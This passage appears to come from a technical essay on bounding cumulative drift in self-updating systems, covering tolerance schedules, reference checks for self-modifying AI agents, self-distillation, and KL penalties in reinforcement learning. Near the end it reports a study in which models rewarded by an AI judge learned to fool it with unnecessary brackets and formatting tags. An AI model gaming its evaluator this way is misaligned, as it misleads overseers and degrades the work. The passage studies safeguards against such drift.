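Restoring an earlier version repairs drift after it has happened, but developers can also limit total drift in advance. They can choose per-step tolerances that sum to at most the total bound $\Delta$, or check how far each new version is from a stored one.

### Tolerances that add up to a fixed total

Suppose the lender accepts a total drift of at most $\Delta = 10$ units, or 1,000 changed decisions. If the managers know they will make $N$ updates, they can set the per-step tolerance to $\Delta/N$. With 100 updates, each may change at most 10 decisions. The total then can't exceed 1,000, and nobody has to keep the original program.

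But the tolerance has to be small enough for the worst case, in which every update uses its whole allowance. A correction that affects 50 decisions takes five updates, even if all the updates before it changed nothing. If the program is still in use after 100 updates, the managers have to freeze it or accept a higher total.

If nobody knows $N$, the tolerance can shrink over time. The series $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots$ adds up to $\pi^2/6$, so a tolerance at step $k$ of

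$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{6\Delta}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

adds up to exactly $\Delta$ over infinitely many steps. The first update may change 607 decisions, the second 151 and the tenth 6. From the 25th update on, the tolerance is less than one decision, so the program can never change again.

Other schedules are only somewhat better. If the tolerances never increase and add up to at most $\Delta$, then the first $k$ of them are all at least as large as $\varepsilon_k$, so

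$$k\,\varepsilon_k \le \Delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon_k \le \frac{\Delta}{k}.$$

Under any such schedule, the hundredth update can change at most 10 decisions, and the 1,001st can't change even one.

Smaller tolerances also take more test cases to check by sampling. Halving the difference a test has to detect quadruples the number of cases it needs. If the tolerance for the $k$th check is proportional to $1/k^2$, the sample must be proportional to $k^4$, so the tenth check needs 10,000 times as many cases as the first.

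### Path-length budgets and checks against the original

A budget for path length is more flexible. The lender adds up the sizes of all updates and stops when the sum reaches $\Delta$. Total drift can't exceed path length, so it stays within $\Delta$. Any budget one update doesn't use remains available for later ones. The lender needs only the log to keep track of the sum.

The drawback of a path-length budget is that it also counts steps that cancel out. A hundred random steps of 1 unit use up a budget of 100 units, but typically leave the agent only about 10 units from where it started. If the lender instead limited the distance from the original to 100 units, random steps along one line would take 10,000 updates on average to reach the limit. Undoing a mistake also uses as much of the path-length budget as making it did.

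Measurement errors also use up the budget. Suppose the lender estimates each change in the approval rate from a sample, with a measurement error $\nu$ of half a percentage point. The errors are as often negative as positive, but path length counts only their size, which averages about $0.8\nu$. A hundred checks of a program that never changed would use up about 40 percentage points. The budget also has to use a true distance, because developers can make a sum of KL divergences as small as they like by splitting the change into enough small steps.

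A check against the original avoids these problems. The limit on drift stays at $\Delta$ however many steps the program takes, steps that cancel out don't count toward it, and measurement errors don't accumulate. But the lender has to keep the original in working order, and the program can jump from one side of the original to the other in a single step unless the rule also limits the size of each step.

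The table compares the four rules for a total bound of 1,000 decisions.

| Rule | Largest possible 100th update | What the lender has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tolerances for 100 updates | 10 decisions | The planned number of updates |
| Shrinking schedule | None | A count of updates |
| Path-length budget | Whatever is left of the 1,000 | A log of step sizes |
| Check against the original | 2,000 decisions | A working copy of the original |

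### References that follow the agent

As the original gets older, the lender may prefer to check against a more recent version. Suppose the current version becomes the new reference after every $m$ updates. Each version may differ from its reference by $\Delta$, and each new reference may differ from the last by $\Delta$, so total drift can reach $\Delta$ for every $m$ updates, or

$$D_N \le \Delta \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil,$$

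where the brackets mean rounding up. If the postcode weight may be at most 0.25 from its reference and the lender resets the reference every 12 monthly updates, the weight can reach 1 at the 37th update.

If each step also had a tolerance of 0.01, this check would never reject an update, because 12 steps add up to at most 0.12. Resetting the reference adds protection only if $m$ is greater than $\Delta/\varepsilon$, which is 25 updates here.

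The reference can also be a running average that gives the newest version $x_k$ a weight of $a$:

$$r_k = (1-a)\,r_{k-1} + a\,x_k.$$

If a version is $\Delta$ above the reference, including it raises the reference by $a\Delta$, so the next version can be $a\Delta$ higher too. After a first step of $\Delta$, the agent can therefore move $a\Delta$ at every update. With $a = 0.1$, the postcode weight can jump to 0.25 at the first update and then rise by 0.025 a month, reaching 1 at the 31st update.

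Any reference that catches up with the agent at a steady pace has the same weakness, because an agent at the limit can wait until it has room to move again. If the agent stays still and the reference at least halves the distance between them within $m$ updates, the agent can then move another $\Delta/2$ and wait again. Drift is slower than with a stepwise comparison, but it still grows in proportion to the number of updates.

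It grows more slowly only if the reference becomes harder and harder to move. If the reference is the plain average of all versions so far, including the original, each new version changes it less than the one before. The permitted drift is then

$$\Delta\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

which has no ceiling but grows only like the logarithm of $N$.

| Reference | Permitted drift after 100 updates | After 10,000 updates |
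|---|---|---|
| The original | $\Delta$ | $\Delta$ |
| Average of all versions so far | $5.2\Delta$ | $9.8\Delta$ |
| Reset every 50 updates | $2\Delta$ | $200\Delta$ |
| Running average with $a = 0.02$ | $3\Delta$ | $201\Delta$ |
| The version just before | $100\Delta$ | $10{,}000\Delta$ |

### Testing each replacement of the reference

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a compromise for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. The developers decide in advance which abilities to protect. An update must clearly beat the current version on at least one main objective, and on every protected ability it can be worse than a fixed reference by no more than a set tolerance. The developers freeze each update before testing it and use fresh test cases, so the agent can't adjust the update to fit the test.

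Developers may replace the reference, but only after testing the new one against the old one, with a separate tolerance. Let $Q$ be the score on a protected ability, from 0 to 1. Let $A_0, \dots, A_K$ be the successive references and $X$ the current version. The total change since the original is

$$Q(X) - Q(A_0) = [Q(X) - Q(A_K)] + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} [Q(A_{k+1}) - Q(A_k)].$$

If $\tau$ is the tolerance for updates, the first bracket is at least $-\tau$. If $\rho_k$ is the tolerance for a replacement, each later bracket is at least $-\rho_k$. The total loss is therefore at most

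$$\tau + \rho_0 + \rho_1 + \dots + \rho_{K-1}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.05 for updates and 0.01 for each of five reference replacements, the limit on the total loss is $0.05 + 5 \times 0.01 = 0.10$, so an ability that started at 0.80 can't fall below 0.70. If the developers had made the current version the reference five times without a separate test, each replacement could have locked in a loss of 0.05. Updates after the last replacement could have added another 0.05, for a total of 0.30.

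The permitted loss depends on the number of replacements, not the number of updates, so a thousand updates between two replacements permit no more loss than one. With 20 replacements at 0.01 each, the formula permits a loss of 0.25. Developers who want a permanent limit have to stop replacing the reference at some point or shrink the replacement tolerances.

Small replacement tolerances require a lot of data. Lonkar gives a conservative formula for the number of test cases needed to make a good candidate almost certain to pass. In an example with three measures and an overall error risk of 5%, the first test needs 84,564 cases per measure if the candidate's true score is 0.1 above the pass mark. The number is inversely proportional to the square of that gap. With a replacement tolerance of 0.01, a new reference that is as good as the old one is only 0.01 above the pass mark, so it needs about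 8.5 million cases per measure. One that is better by 0.09 needs only 84,564. The scheme therefore makes it easier to replace the reference when the agent has clearly improved.

The total risk of wrongly approving something must also stay within a fixed limit. Lonkar divides this risk among all tests of updates and references, giving the $j$th test a share proportional to $1/j^2$, the same series used in the shrinking schedule. This requires much less data than shrinking the tolerance, because the data needed grow only logarithmically as the permitted risk falls. The hundredth test is allowed a ten-thousandth of the first test's risk but needs only 2.7 times as many cases.

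The limit on total loss holds only if the measures and the mix of tasks stay the same. Otherwise the differences in the formula don't add up to the total. Lonkar's only test used simulated scores instead of a real agent, and it examined a correction for evaluators that overrate updates. When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25, a rule without the correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated runs, and the full rule accepted none. But when Lonkar estimated the correction from unrepresentative cases, the full rule accepted harmful updates in every run. The simulation never replaced a reference, so it didn't test the limit on total loss, which only the proof supports.

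### Other rules for agents that modify themselves

A stepwise comparison can be safe if it requires a gain instead of tolerating a loss. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use each adopted version as the reference for the next update. An update has to gain more on tasks where the current agent fails than it could lose on tasks where the agent succeeds, after allowing for measurement error. They prove that, with high probability, the guaranteed gains then add up, just as small losses would. If every update gains at least 0.01, ten updates gain at least 0.10 in total.

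The same arithmetic limits the number of updates. Scores can't exceed 1, so an agent that starts at 0.70 can make at most 30 updates that each gain 0.01. Progress stops sooner than that, because all the change the rule permits on successful tasks counts as a possible loss. Suppose the agent fails on 10% of tasks and the rule permits an average change of 0.05 on the rest. Even with no measurement error, no further improvement can be confirmed under the rule once the average score reaches $1 - 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.955$.

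A rising average can also hide losses on particular tasks. Cai and colleagues limit these losses by capping path length, which is the average size of the change per task, summed over all adopted updates. This cap grows with every update, so over a long series it does little to limit how far the agent can move from the original on any one task. Lonkar's scheme protects each chosen ability separately, but it can also miss losses on tasks within an ability.

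Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tried a similar test on real agents that wrote themselves behaviour rules after failures. Where possible, the system replayed up to five recorded sessions with the new rule. It kept the rule only if the score that had prompted it improved by at least 0.05 and no other measured score fell by that much. Of the 383 rules that failed this replay test, 211 had improved their target score but damaged something that had worked before.

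Testing each rule separately was not always enough. In one run, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last. Every rule had passed its test, but the agent's lead over an unmodified copy fell from 0.017 to −0.016, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second check, which replayed stored cases with all the rules together, missed the decline because it was set to detect drops of 0.05 in individual cases, and the loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. The decline showed up only in the comparison with the unmodified copy, a fixed reference run on the same tasks. Tayebati and colleagues had such data for five runs, and in three of them the lead tended to grow, so it isn't clear how common the problem is.

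### The case against a fixed reference

A limit on all change also blocks wanted change, such as the loan program's rise from 70% to 95% accuracy. Limiting only losses, as Lonkar does, avoids this, but once the agent has improved, it can lose those gains and still be within the limit, because losses are measured against the original agent.

A reference can also become outdated, as Lonkar acknowledges. If the lender introduces a new type of loan, the original program may give arbitrary answers about it, and sensible decisions that differ from those answers will count as drift.

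A comparison with the original's old results can count changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a recession, as drift in the agent. Running the original on today's applicants removes this error but leaves a subtler one. Suppose the recession turns 8% of applications from good risks into bad ones. A newer program that still approves only good risks will refuse these applications, while the original, which doesn't account for the recession, will approve them. The comparison will show 8 units of drift, even though the newer program, not the original, meets the lender's standard. The managers have to decide whether to preserve the original's decisions or the standard behind them.

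Cai and colleagues account separately for changes in the mix of tasks. They subtract the total variation distance between the old and new mixes from the guaranteed gain. If that distance is 0.03, an unchanged agent's average score can still change by up to 0.03.

Experiments with self-distillation give mixed evidence on how much a fixed reference limits a model's performance. In this method, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra help, such as a worked solution. This teacher is a target rather than a limit, but developers still have to decide whether to keep it fixed or update it as the model changes. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that a fixed teacher kept training stable but gave consistently worse results than a teacher that was a running average of the model. When the teacher was always identical to the current model, small random changes fed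 back on themselves and training broke down.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found the opposite for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A teacher that was a running average of the model's versions, with a weight of 0.05 on the newest, did more damage than a fixed teacher. Training made the model more confident, which made the teacher more confident, and training on that teacher then increased the model's confidence further. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate.

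The speed of the average may explain part of the disagreement. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), a study of image models, a fixed teacher did as well as a moving one at first but led to a lower final score. The best teacher was a running average with a weight of 0.001. If the average is updated at every training step, the original still makes up $0.999^{500}$, or 61%, of this teacher after the 500-step run. With a weight of 0.05, less than 1% of the original is left after 100 steps. When the teacher in *PE-OPSD* followed the model too closely, the images had obvious flaws and scored lower than before training.

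*When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) replaced the teacher at regular intervals. Replacing it every one or two steps left the model without an independent standard, while replacing it every 50 steps could help correct the model. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so drift had very few replacements over which to build up. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) penalizes distance from a recent checkpoint because a fixed one could restrict learning. This kept drift under control in its experiments. However, drift can add up across resets, which suggests that such a penalty can control it over a training run of limited length but not over an unlimited series of updates.

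### Reference models in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning of language models is a good test case, because developers have tried fixed references, moving references and none at all. With a reference, training typically maximizes

$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL},$$

where KL is the divergence of the model from the reference and $\beta$ is the price per nat. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can raise the reward by at most 1. A model whose penalty exceeds 1 would therefore do worse than the reference itself. So for the model that maximizes this formula,

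$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 10 nats. A penalty with a fixed reference thus works as a limit on the total.

Resetting the reference raises this limit. The best model for a given reference multiplies the reference's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. If that model becomes the next reference, the next round multiplies by the same factor again, so after $i$ rounds the total factor is proportional to $e^{ir/\beta}$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single round with a penalty of $\beta/i$ has the same optimum. The limit on KL from the initial model is then $i/\beta$, so ten rounds raise it from 10 nats to 100.

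Some developers drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does so for models that learn to write long chains of reasoning. It argues that such a model has to move far from the initial one, so the restriction is unnecessary. The method keeps a per-step tolerance on how much training can gain from changing a word's probability, but it doesn't limit the total change. The trained model scored 50% on a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a simpler method. *DAPO* didn't test how much dropping the penalty contributed to this improvement.

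*DAPO* rewards a model only for a correct final answer, which a program can check reliably. A penalty may matter more when the model can deceive whoever gives the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics, once with rewards from a program that checked answers and formatting and once with rewards from another language model acting as judge. The table gives the share of test questions the models answered correctly.

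| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | Penalty with fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program, the penalty was useless or harmful. With the judge and no penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and formatting tags, and the larger model ended up far worse than before training. These are small models, and the results for the larger one come from single runs, but they fit the general argument that drift towards a goal is harmless if the goal is right, and that limiting total drift protects against a wrong one.

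Resets had mixed results in the same study. On a summarization task, using resets instead of a fixed reference raised one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78% but made no real difference for another. On a more general set of instructions, resets were slightly better for one model and worse for the other two. Lowering $\beta$ alone didn't match the resets on the summarization task, even though the two have the same optimum in theory. Real training doesn't reach that optimum, so the result depends on the route training takes.

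A reference can also steady training without limiting total drift. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a small model to reverse sequences of seven symbols, rewarding it only when the whole answer was right. The model got 14.5% of sequences wrong with a KL penalty and 66.6% wrong without it. The penalty's reference was the latest snapshot of the model, so it restrained each step but not the total drift.

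Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* how a moving reference can help. They construct a case in which the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six, so asking it a dozen times would probably be enough to get it. Basic reinforcement learning nevertheless makes that answer extremely rare at first, while the average reward keeps rising because other fairly good answers become more common. The model then has almost no examples of the best answer to learn from, and the time it needs to recover grows exponentially as developers demand a result closer to the best possible.

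A penalty with a fixed reference doesn't prevent this. To let the model come close to the best possible reward in the end, the penalty has to be weak, and a weak penalty can't stop the early decline. If the developers reset the reference after each round, they can use a strong penalty and still make progress over many rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that if training solves each round accurately enough, the shortfall from the best possible reward after $i$ rounds is at most

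$$\frac{\beta \ln(2C)}{i}.$$

Here $C$ is the average number of attempts the original model needs to give a best answer. With $C = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, reducing the shortfall to 0.01 takes 249 rounds. For most questions, the model's chance of giving a best answer stays at least half the original model's throughout training.

This last guarantee compares every version with the original, even though the training rule uses a moving reference. But it protects only the answers with the highest reward. The theory doesn't limit other changes, and it depends on large ones. If every round reaches its optimum, the log-odds between two answers change by the same amount each time. After 249 rounds with $\beta = 1$, the odds of an answer with a reward of 1.0 over one with a reward of 0.9 have grown by a factor of $e^{24.9}$, or about 65 billion.

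Huang and colleagues prove their full results on training time for a simplified model that gives one complete answer to each question. They also treat the reward as the goal. If the reward is flawed, the same theorem implies that resets take the model as close to that reward's optimum as the number of rounds allows.
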